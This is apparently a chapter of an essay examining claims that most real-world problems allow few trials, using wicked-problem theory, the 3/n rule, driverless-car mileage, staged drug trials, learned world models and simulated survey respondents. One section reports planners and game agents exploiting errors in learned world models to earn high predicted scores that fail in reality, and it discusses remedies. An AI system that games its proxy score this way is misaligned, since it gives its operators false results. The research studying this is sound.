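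## When a trial is costly, harmful or cannot be repeated

The manager could raise salaries in half of the company's offices for a year instead of estimating the effect. If fewer people then left those offices than the others, the raise would be the likely reason. This trial would provide evidence that averaging any number of estimates cannot. But it would cost a year's extra pay, and reversing the raise afterwards would probably cause people to leave.

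Pfister and Jud's third premise is that most problems in the physical world and in human affairs allow only one attempt, or a few. They write "most" in the abstract and the conclusion, but "many" in the body of the paper. To judge the stronger claim, it helps to know what stops people from trying things.

### Six obstacles

A trial may cost too much, take too long, put someone in danger or be impossible to undo. Its result may be ambiguous, so that nobody knows whether the attempt worked. It may also change the problem, so that a second attempt faces a different one. The entries below are rough judgments about typical cases.

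| | Price | Delay | Danger | Can anyone undo it? | Is the result clear? | Does trying change the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | Pennies | A minute | Almost none | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bridge | Millions | Years | High if it collapses | Only by rebuilding | Mostly | Hardly |
| Drug, in one patient | Varies | Days to years | Sometimes high | Often not | Rarely | Sometimes |
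| Surgical operation | Thousands | Weeks to years | High | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
| School reform | Millions | Years | Low, but pupils may learn less | Not for those pupils | Rarely | Yes |
| Peace negotiation | Little, for one offer | Days to years | High | No | Rarely | Yes |

None of these obstacles is serious for the coffee machine, one of Pfister and Jud's two main examples. The other example, driving, has two of them, danger and irreversibility, but a car journey is cheap and short, and it is usually obvious whether it went well.

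The obstacles also have different remedies. A rich sponsor can pay for expensive trials, and running many at once saves time. Small doses reduce danger. Comparing two large groups of patients may show whether a treatment works when one patient's recovery is ambiguous. Engineers sometimes get a second attempt even at a bridge. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under the crowds at its opening in June 2000 that it closed two days later. Its engineers measured how walkers pushed it sideways, fitted dampers, and reopened it in 2002.

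Repeating a trial doesn't help when the trial changes the problem. An offer in a peace negotiation reveals how much the government is willing to give up, and the other side will remember this when it hears the next offer. A negotiator who made a thousand offers to find an acceptable one would lose all bargaining power.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, made a similar argument about public policy half a century before Pfister and Jud, who do not cite them. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called social problems such as crime and poverty "wicked", meaning treacherous rather than immoral, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of mathematics and chess. Three of the ten properties they listed for wicked problems are close to Pfister and Jud's premises.

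Rittel and Webber argued that there is no immediate or final test of a solution to a policy problem. A policy goes on having effects for years, and a late harm may outweigh the early benefits. People with different interests also judge the same results differently. Rittel and Webber concluded that a policy can be better or worse but not correct or incorrect. This goes further than Pfister and Jud, who say only that the solver cannot check a solution in advance.

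Every attempt to solve a planning problem has lasting consequences, unlike a lost game of chess, which doesn't affect the next one. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away as if nothing had happened, because by then it has spent the money and changed many people's lives. Rittel and Webber concluded that the planner "has no right to be wrong". Nobody blames a scientist for proposing a hypothesis that turns out to be false, but planners are responsible for what their plans do to people.

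Third, wicked problems have no well-described set of permissible operations. The rules of chess define every legal move, but there is no such list of allowed ways to reduce street crime. Someone could change how the police work, or change which acts are crimes. Pfister and Jud's fifth premise is nearly the same.

The lack of a final test hurts search less than it may seem to, because imperfect checks can be very useful. Surgeons learn a good deal from five-year survival rates, although a complication could still appear in the sixth year. A city can measure traffic, noise and accidents a year after a road opens. These measures are proxy scores and have all the faults of other proxies.

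Even when every attempt counts, others can learn from it, as a second city can learn from the first city's motorway. Rittel and Webber wrote that wicked problems offer no opportunity to learn by trial and error. They also argued that every wicked problem is essentially unique, so two cities may look alike and still differ in some way that matters more than all their similarities. Such differences sometimes exist, but if they always did, experience would be useless in politics, and people would do no better than machines.

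Later critics objected to the sharp division between wicked and tame problems. In *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), John Alford and Brian Head treated wickedness as a matter of degree that depends on how complex the problem is and how much the people involved disagree. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe rejected the concept altogether in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2019), partly because they thought Rittel and Webber had overstated the contrast between social problems and those of natural science. The table of obstacles supports the critics on this point, since a drug and a school reform share several obstacles and neither is as hopeless as the word "wicked" suggests.

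### What a few successes prove

Suppose that a new method fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising, and usually count a chance below 5% as surprising. The limit is then the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

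p ≈ 3/n

After n successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The approximation is too high for very small n, so the table gives exact values.

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A surgeon whose first ten operations with a new technique all go well can't rule out that it fails one patient in four. A run of successes becomes convincing evidence that the new technique is better once the old one would have produced about three failures in the same number of operations. This takes a long time if the old technique rarely fails.

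A few trials can be much more useful for choosing between candidates than for proving that one is reliable. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 10%. Someone tries each once, keeps the one that worked, and tosses a coin if both or neither did. This picks the better method 90% of the time. If the second method works 80% of the time instead, the same procedure picks the better one only 55% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. So a solver with only a few attempts can weed out very bad candidates, but can't reliably tell a good one from a slightly better one.

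### Hundreds of millions of miles

The rule is hard to meet when failures are rare, as they are in driving. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

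A perfect record over that distance would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would mean driving until about 96 people had died, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, and (1.96/0.2)² is about 96. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the figures for injuries and for crashes of all kinds.

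| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and allows a one-in-five chance that the test fails to detect the difference. If they were only 5% safer, showing that they had a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

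In December 2025, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that there was no reason to assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is right, but a company is unlikely to put 100,000 cars on the road without customers in them, so it would be selling the cars while still testing them.

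Something like this has now happened on a smaller scale. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the RAND report. Waymo, which grew out of that project, announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of June. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

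The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo does not claim to have had none. Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, 270 million miles of driving would lead to only about three deaths.

For serious injuries the evidence is much better. Over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and its cars had about three. A difference this large is easy to detect. The results for single cities show how much depends on the number of expected failures. Waymo's cars had no such crash in three of the five cities, which amounts to a 100% reduction in each, but this means very different things:

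| | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that equally safe cars would have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 29% |

The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's mileage and its estimates of human crash rates. The clean record in Los Angeles is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) first included Atlanta in June, and the clean record there shows almost nothing so far.

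These are Waymo's figures about its own product, although it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco they were involved in only 35% fewer crashes overall, and in Austin, where there was little data, they were involved in 4% more. The Drive, a motoring site, considered the data's limits the real lesson of the study. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar reservation, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways.

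The calculation also assumes that the same software is being tested throughout. Waymo keeps changing its software, and its statistics combine all the versions. If every version had to drive 275 million miles, the company could never approve an update. Waymo says that it approves each version through a separate safety review, and that the mileage shows afterwards whether those reviews were sound. In effect, the 270 million miles are a test of how Waymo approves software more than of the software now in its cars.

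### Making a trial survivable

Waymo could collect so many miles only because it made the early ones less dangerous. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers put a trained driver behind the wheel to take over when something was about to go wrong, and engineers later worked out whether the car would have crashed on its own. This method removes most of the danger of a failed trial but keeps much of the information. Waymo still works in stages. In July 2026 it began driving a new model of car with a specialist on board, and it announced driverless service in four more cities, first for employees and later for the public.

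Drug developers also work in stages. They typically give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, then to a few thousand. The 3/n rule shows why this is sensible. If 30 people have taken the drug without serious harm, it could still harm about one person in ten. After 300 the limit is one in a hundred, and after 3,000 it is one in a thousand. If n people have taken the drug safely and the next stage is ten times as large, a drug that causes harm at the highest rate the rule allows would harm about 10n × 3/n, or 30, people in that stage, however large n is. Doctors watching the results can stop the trial well before that many people are harmed.

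Even a small trial can harm more people than necessary. In 2006 a London clinic gave six volunteers an experimental antibody, a few minutes apart, and all six became critically ill. If the clinic had waited a day after the first injection, it would probably have harmed only one person. Regulators have since advised researchers to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the rest. Large trials can still miss rare reactions. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients, so doctors may discover it only after the drug is on sale.

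A pilot can also succeed without showing that the full programme will. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes did better in reading and mathematics. When California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, it suddenly needed many more teachers, hired a lot of inexperienced ones, and lost some of the benefit. Tennessee's experiment was too small to cause a teacher shortage, so it could not test the effect of one.

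Peace negotiators can also use a kind of reversible trial. They may send an unofficial intermediary with an offer that the government can later deny, or agree to a week-long ceasefire. This allows each side to learn something before it commits itself, although the negotiation still cannot be repeated.

One could object that these methods make trials safer but still allow only a few pilots, whereas a system can try thousands of candidates on a grid puzzle. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilots as only one method among several, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in, and they expected some uncertainty to remain. Waymo cites later RAND modelling in which introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting until they were much safer. The danger of a trial should therefore be compared with the danger of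 carrying on as before.

### Laboratories that run thousands of trials

In some physical domains, testing large numbers of candidates already works. In *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025), Zhang, Ren and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe CRESt, a system that searches for materials to speed up the chemical reactions in a fuel cell. AI models suggest recipes based on published research and earlier results, and robots mix and test them. In three months the system tried more than 900 recipes and ran about 3,500 tests. The best material combined eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, a standard but expensive choice.

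Although 900 is a large number of trials, it is only about one in a thousand of the 888,030 recipes possible when mixing eight elements in steps of 5%. The choice of recipes must have mattered a great deal. People had chosen the goal and built the equipment. Cameras watched for faults, such as a sample slightly out of place, and the system suggested corrections to the researchers.

In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The laboratory makes proteins in small wells, using the contents of broken-up cells. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of producing one protein by 40%. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures. The result comes from the companies themselves.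 It covers only one protein, and the recipe may not work as well for others.

The model could learn from its results only six times, because the laboratory ran thousands of the 36,000 mixtures at once. Running many trials together is a good way to deal with slow experiments when each one is cheap, but it would not help a city that could build only one motorway.

Experiments in both laboratories are counterexamples to the idea that physical problems as such do not allow massive trialling, but they depended on several conditions. Each trial was cheap, fairly quick and harmless, an instrument measured the result, and a failed mixture did not affect the next one. People had also supplied the ingredients and specified the quantity to improve. The experiments fit Pfister and Jud's other premises quite well, since they had a given set of operations and a way to check results, though only after each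 trial.

### "Many" and "most"

Whether *most* problems allow only a few attempts depends on whether similar problems count as one. A driver has only one attempt at crossing a busy junction at a given moment, and in this sense nearly everything people do is a single attempt. But in 270 million miles of driving, a system meets many similar junctions and can use what it learns at one when it reaches another, so it can have millions of attempts at the same kind of problem.

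Pfister and Jud would probably answer that this produces a skill, whereas intelligence is needed for conditions that nobody has practised. That answer is consistent with their definitions, but it narrows the premise to problems that are both hard to try out and unlike earlier ones. They give no reason to think that most problems in the physical world are of this kind, and their own examples, coffee and cars, are among the most familiar.

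People also get few attempts at such problems. Governments repeal failed reforms, treaties break down, and surgeons lose patients while learning a new operation. Much of what lets a person get something right the first time comes from other people's earlier failures. Needing a record of those failures would not by itself make a machine less general than a person.

Surgery, school reform and diplomacy are enough to justify "many", but neither Pfister and Jud nor Rittel and Webber offer a count that would support "most". The premise is strongest for problems like the peace negotiation, where the result is ambiguous and each attempt changes the situation. Money, patience and careful staging can make other trials possible, but they can't let a negotiator try again with an opponent who is unaffected by the first attempt.

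## Simulating the trial instead of running it

A negotiator who can't repeat an offer can still imagine how the other side would respond to it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, argued that this kind of rehearsal is one of the main uses of thought. He supposed that the brain contains a "small-scale model" of the world and of its owner's possible actions. Someone with such a model can try out several actions in their head, choose the best, and prepare for emergencies. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will carry a train without building the bridge and testing it.

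Craik used the word "model" to mean a mechanism that works like the thing it imitates in the respects that matter, even if it looks different. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that added several regular oscillations together. Their sum closely followed the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. Craik also warned that every model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

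Pfister and Jud's fourth premise is that a simulation works only under known conditions, where a ready-made skill would be enough anyway. A simulation that leaves out something important will mislead, but it is less clear what happens when conditions are partly new, as when a robot that has handled many cups enters an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Planning with a learned world model

Engineers used to write simulations by hand, but an AI system can now learn one from recordings. Such a *world model* predicts what would follow from an action. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at Meta in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a compressed description of those parts instead of every pixel. This let it ignore details like the exact position of each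 leaf on a tree. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how the description of a scene would change if the arm made a certain movement.

The robot receives a photograph of the result it should produce, such as a cup in a new position. It then repeats these steps:

1. The planner generates 800 possible movements at random. (To plan further ahead, it would generate sequences of movements.)
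2. The world model predicts the scene that each candidate would lead to.
3. The planner scores each candidate by how closely the predicted scene matches the photograph.
4. The planner generates 800 new candidates similar to the best ones and scores them too, for ten rounds in all.
5. The robot carries out the first movement of the resulting plan.
6. The camera records the new scene, and the planner starts again from there.

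The planner simulates 8,000 candidate movements for each one the robot actually makes. Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else takes up to 18 movements, so the planner can simulate more than 140,000 candidates during the task.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings. They compared it with Octo, a system that turns camera images into movements without planning. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

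| Task | Octo | Planning with V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a given point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the first task includes the second. With so few attempts, only the larger differences are informative. But without any practice in the new laboratories, the planner did far better than Octo on most object-handling tasks.

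The laboratories and the arrangement of objects were new, but the arm was the same type as in the recordings. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot two extra photographs, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination.

Pfister and Jud also object that some actions have to happen faster than a simulation can run. That is a problem here, because the planner took 16 seconds to choose each movement, which is too slow to catch a falling cup. A competing world model that generated full video took four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task.

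### How errors grow

The tests used short plans partly because the model's predictions get worse the further ahead they go. The model predicts the second step from its own prediction of the first, including any mistake in it.

Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most e, and that an existing error grows by at most a factor of L at each step. After one step the error is at most e. After two it is at most Le + e, and after three it is at most L²e + Le + e. Adding up the series for T steps gives

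e(L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

if L is not 1, and simply Te if it is. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this kind for learned models. The table shows what it means for a robot whose predictions are off by up to one centimetre per step.

| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
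| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |

The first column covers systems like a marble in a bowl, which ends up near the bottom wherever it starts. The last column covers systems like a marble on top of a dome, where a tiny difference in starting position decides which side it rolls down. The figures are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel out.

Frequent observation stops the errors from building up. If the robot observes the scene after every fifth step, the planner can replace its prediction with the actual position, and the error in the last column never exceeds 7.4 centimetres. In Meta's tests, the robot observed the scene after every movement. This works as long as an early mistake can still be corrected, which is not the case if the robot drops a cup and breaks it.

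According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning in short pieces also fails when the target lies beyond the last step the model imagines, even if every prediction is perfect. For example, someone trying to get from a room to the street may first have to walk away from the street to reach the door. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead and chooses the path that ends closest to the street will walk into the wall.

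Long plans can fail for reasons other than inaccurate prediction. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner in a simulated pair of rooms that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three versions of its world model, the one with the least accurate single-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The paper concludes that the model already contained the necessary information, and that the problem was how the planner scored imagined outcomes.

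### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

The error bound assumes that no single prediction is off by more than e. A planner can easily violate this assumption because it looks for the action with the best predicted result, and a predicted result may look good only because the model is wrong. Any choice by highest proxy score has the same problem.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the copy from shooting at all. In one version of the copy, agents got a perfect score most of the time but did worse in the actual game than a player moving at random.

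Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens as a search gets longer. One of their tasks, Wall, requires moving through a door between two rooms. The planner worked much like Meta's, with 300 candidate plans in each round, and after every round they carried out its current plan to see whether it worked. The plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the world model predicted that the plans kept improving.

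Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. The images showed the player moving twice as far as the position labels indicated, so the model learned to underestimate movement by half. As a result, the planner chose movements that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the model, the 30-round search solved 82% of the problems.

They also estimated how much of the planner's preference for one plan over another was justified. In round 10, an average of 85% of the predicted difference between two plans appeared when they carried out both. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so more than half of the predicted difference the planner was using to choose between plans was error.

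Wall was one of the worst of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planning method that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that a plan from earlier in the search had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8% or less, including two where it was zero. The risk of a long search inside a learned model therefore varied widely between combinations.

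Their remedy is to compare each plan with its own predicted consequences. A small additional network takes two successive predicted scenes and estimates the total movement needed to get from one to the other. If the plan contains a much larger movement, the planner lowers the plan's score. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Where the planner already worked well, the remedy brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. Developers therefore need to check first whether their planner has the problem, which Tian and colleagues suggest doing with about 50 test runs.

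Observing and replanning also help, as they do with accumulated errors. The usual procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds and plans again from the result. It solved 88% of problems with two plans per problem. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%.

Other researchers limit the planner to familiar actions. The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) considers only movements similar to those its ordinary controller would make, which makes exploitation less common but does not eliminate it. This limit may also exclude the movement needed to solve an unusual problem.

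Developers can also retrain the world model on the situations the planner leads it into. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports on an agent for a ten-hero battle game that practised only in imagined games and then won 70.2% of its real games when playing one of the two sides. The developers kept correcting the world model with the agent's newest real games. The agent still depended on real trials, but it could practise in many more games than it had to play for real.

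### Testing robots in generated video

Robot developers often have several versions of a controller and want to know which works best. Testing them all on real hardware is slow, and some tests are dangerous. A world model can help compare them even if it is too inaccurate for a long search. Comparing only a few controllers, none of them designed to do well in the simulation, gives less opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes than a long search does.

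Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record if the arms moved in a given way. The controller responds to the generated video for eight seconds as it would to real camera footage, and then a person judges whether the robot completed the task. The team compared eight versions of a controller in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

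The team then made the scenes less familiar by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy, or an object that the controller had never handled, such as a kitchen brush. For the best version of the controller, the simulator predicted that toys would reduce the success rate least, the cloth more, and new objects most. Real tests with copies of the scenes gave almost the same order. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.86, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only a handful of conditions. With new objects, every version of the controller did so badly that it was hard to tell which was best.

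The videos also showed a reason for some of the failures. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which it had handled before.

Simulation is especially useful when a failed trial could hurt someone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. They could look for such behaviour in many generated scenes and repeat only the interesting ones, under safe conditions.

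Two papers from 2026 report even closer agreement. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions. In that test, the world model received the first image of a session and all the actions that followed. If those actions came from the real attempt, they may have revealed part of the result. For example, a second grasp probably means that the robot missed the first time.

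A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right. If four controllers really succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and a simulator predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is a perfect 1. The simulator ranks the controllers correctly, which is enough to choose the best one, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes such rankings as valuable for that reason. But the ranking doesn't help in deciding whether the best controller is safe enough to use.

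The direction of the error matters too. Google DeepMind's simulator underestimated success, but *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that several other world models often overestimated it. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), the simulator tended to underestimate the results of familiar actions and overestimate those of unfamiliar ones, although it still ranked the controllers correctly. A planner that searched freely in such a simulator would favor unfamiliar actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a simulator that ranks today's controllers well may misjudge a future one that enters new situations or exploits a flaw in the video.

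### Simulated respondents

A manager who wants to know how employees would react to a new pay scheme needs a model of people. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so researchers have tried using them in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects.

Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested this on averages in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers showed people different texts or questions and compared their answers. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, and it was no lower for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

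In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate individuals. They interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave a language model each person's transcript. A model with this much information about one person is called a *digital twin*. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the twins reached a relative accuracy of 85%. Relative accuracy adjusts for how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time and their twins match them 68% of the time, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

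*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test. The researchers built twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people and their twins then answered the questions in 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury shopping. Accuracy here means how close each twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is one point off out of a possible six, and scores 83%.

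| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| A language model told 14 facts, such as age and income | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| A language model told over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The long questionnaire barely improved accuracy over the 14 basic facts, and the difference could be due to chance. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

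The results for twins in the two studies look very different partly because the researchers calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions. Nearly everyone says they love their family and dislike paying taxes, so a twin can score well on this measure without any information specific to its person. Peng, Gui and colleagues took one question at a time and tested whether the twins' answers predicted which people would agree more than others.

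More personal information doesn't seem to be enough to solve this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tries to work out which of a person's earlier answers matter for a question, and in which direction, before predicting the response. The researchers tested their system on people and products it had not seen. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses another safeguard. It builds simulated versions of 6,276 survey respondents from their earlier answers, then compares the simulated responses with answers the same people gave later.

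Peng, Gui and colleagues found that the twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, and calculated that this is about as accurate as a survey of ten people. Averaging can cancel out individual errors, but adding more twins would hardly help, because they all come from the same language model and share many of its errors.

This may be compatible with Hewitt's result, because experiments measure a difference between two groups. Suppose simulated employees rate a company half a point too high, whether or not they have heard about a pay rise. Their average rating will be wrong, but the estimated effect of the news can still be right. The evidence for this is mixed. Peng, Gui and colleagues report that twins in an earlier study reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people, and that language models tend to exaggerate the size of effects. A manager could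 perhaps use simulated employees to find the most promising of several announcements, but not to calculate how many resignations a pay rise would prevent.

The experiments were also only partly new to GPT-4. Its training data did not include the unpublished results, but it did include descriptions of many similar studies and of how Americans respond to political messages. Choosing an answer in a survey is much easier than deciding whether to change jobs. None of these studies tested whether simulating people could predict what a real population would do under an unprecedented law or pay scheme.

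### People who respond to the prediction

An accurate model of people can become wrong because someone acts on it. Suppose a company finds that ten employees a year threaten to leave, and that eight of them mean it. A $5,000 raise persuades four of those eight to stay. Offering the raise to all ten costs $50,000 and keeps four people, or $12,500 per person kept. A model trained on these records could reasonably recommend offering the raise to anyone who threatens to leave.

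Employees soon notice that the company rewards threats to leave. The next year 50 people threaten to leave, but still only eight mean it. The company now spends $250,000 to keep the same four people, or $62,500 each. The model correctly described how people behaved when threats brought no reward, but the company changed those conditions by following its recommendation.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Patterns in economic data reflect what people decided to do under the policies of the time, so a new policy may change the patterns that a government relied on to choose it. Pfister and Jud describe a related problem in AI research, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They think this happened with ARC-AGI scores.

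A model can sometimes include people's reaction to its prediction. Suppose 1,000 drivers can each take one of two roads. The first takes 10 + x/50 minutes when x drivers use it, and the second takes 20 + y/50 minutes when y drivers use it. If half the drivers are on each, the journeys take 20 and 30 minutes. If an app then tells everyone to take the first road and they do, that road takes 30 minutes and the empty second road takes 20. The app can instead look for a prediction that stays true after people hear it. With 750 drivers on the first road and 250 on the second, both take 25 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

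This works because the app's designers know what drivers want and how traffic affects travel time. The manager would need to know how many employees are willing to bluff, and records from before the new policy can't show that directly. Simulated employees might not help much either. Peng, Gui and colleagues found that digital twins tend to be more rational than the people they represent, so simulated employees might take advantage of the scheme more readily than real ones would.

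In a peace negotiation, the other side may also be trying to work out what the negotiator predicts it will do. If it knows that the negotiator expects it to give way under pressure, it has a reason to hold out longer. There may still be a stable outcome, as there is with the roads, but each side has good reasons to hide the information the other would need to find it.

### Known conditions and known mechanisms

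Pfister and Jud's claim that simulation needs known conditions is false on one of its two possible readings, that someone must have met the same situation before. Kelvin's machine could predict the tide for a future day because it combined familiar oscillations in a new way. Meta's robot moved objects in laboratories it had no recordings of, and Google DeepMind's simulator predicted roughly how much an unfamiliar toy or cloth would disturb a robot.

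The claim is close to the truth if it means that the simulation must include the main mechanisms at work. But that doesn't mean a ready-made skill would be enough, because a few mechanisms can combine in far more ways than anyone could prepare for. Pfister and Jud nearly admit this when they say that intelligence is also necessary where nobody can supply a skill for every known condition. Simulation is a way to deal with those cases.

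They also overlook how useful a partly accurate simulation can be when real trials are few. Suppose that one plan in ten would work, and that 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones succeed in the simulation. Half of the plans that succeed in the simulation will work in reality. Someone with three real attempts has a 27% chance of finding a plan that works by picking at random, and an 87.5% chance by picking from the plans that succeeded in the simulation. This assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting harm, that the plans fail independently, and that nobody has searched so hard for plans that succeed in the simulation that most of those found would fail in reality.

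Simulations help least when they leave out an important mechanism, as the design of the Millennium Bridge left out the sideways push of walkers. A learned model can have similar gaps without any sign of them. In the Wall task, Tian and colleagues looked at plans for problems that the planner had already solved once. Given one plan that worked and one that failed, the model's predicted score identified the better one 51% of the time, no better than chance. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar situations did only slightly better.

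Tian and colleagues discovered this because they could run the plans and see which ones failed. Robot developers can do the same with a few dozen harmless tasks before trusting a simulation with a dangerous one. A negotiator has no comparable practice cases, because an opponent who is tested with different offers will remember the earlier ones.

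## Problems that come without a set of operations

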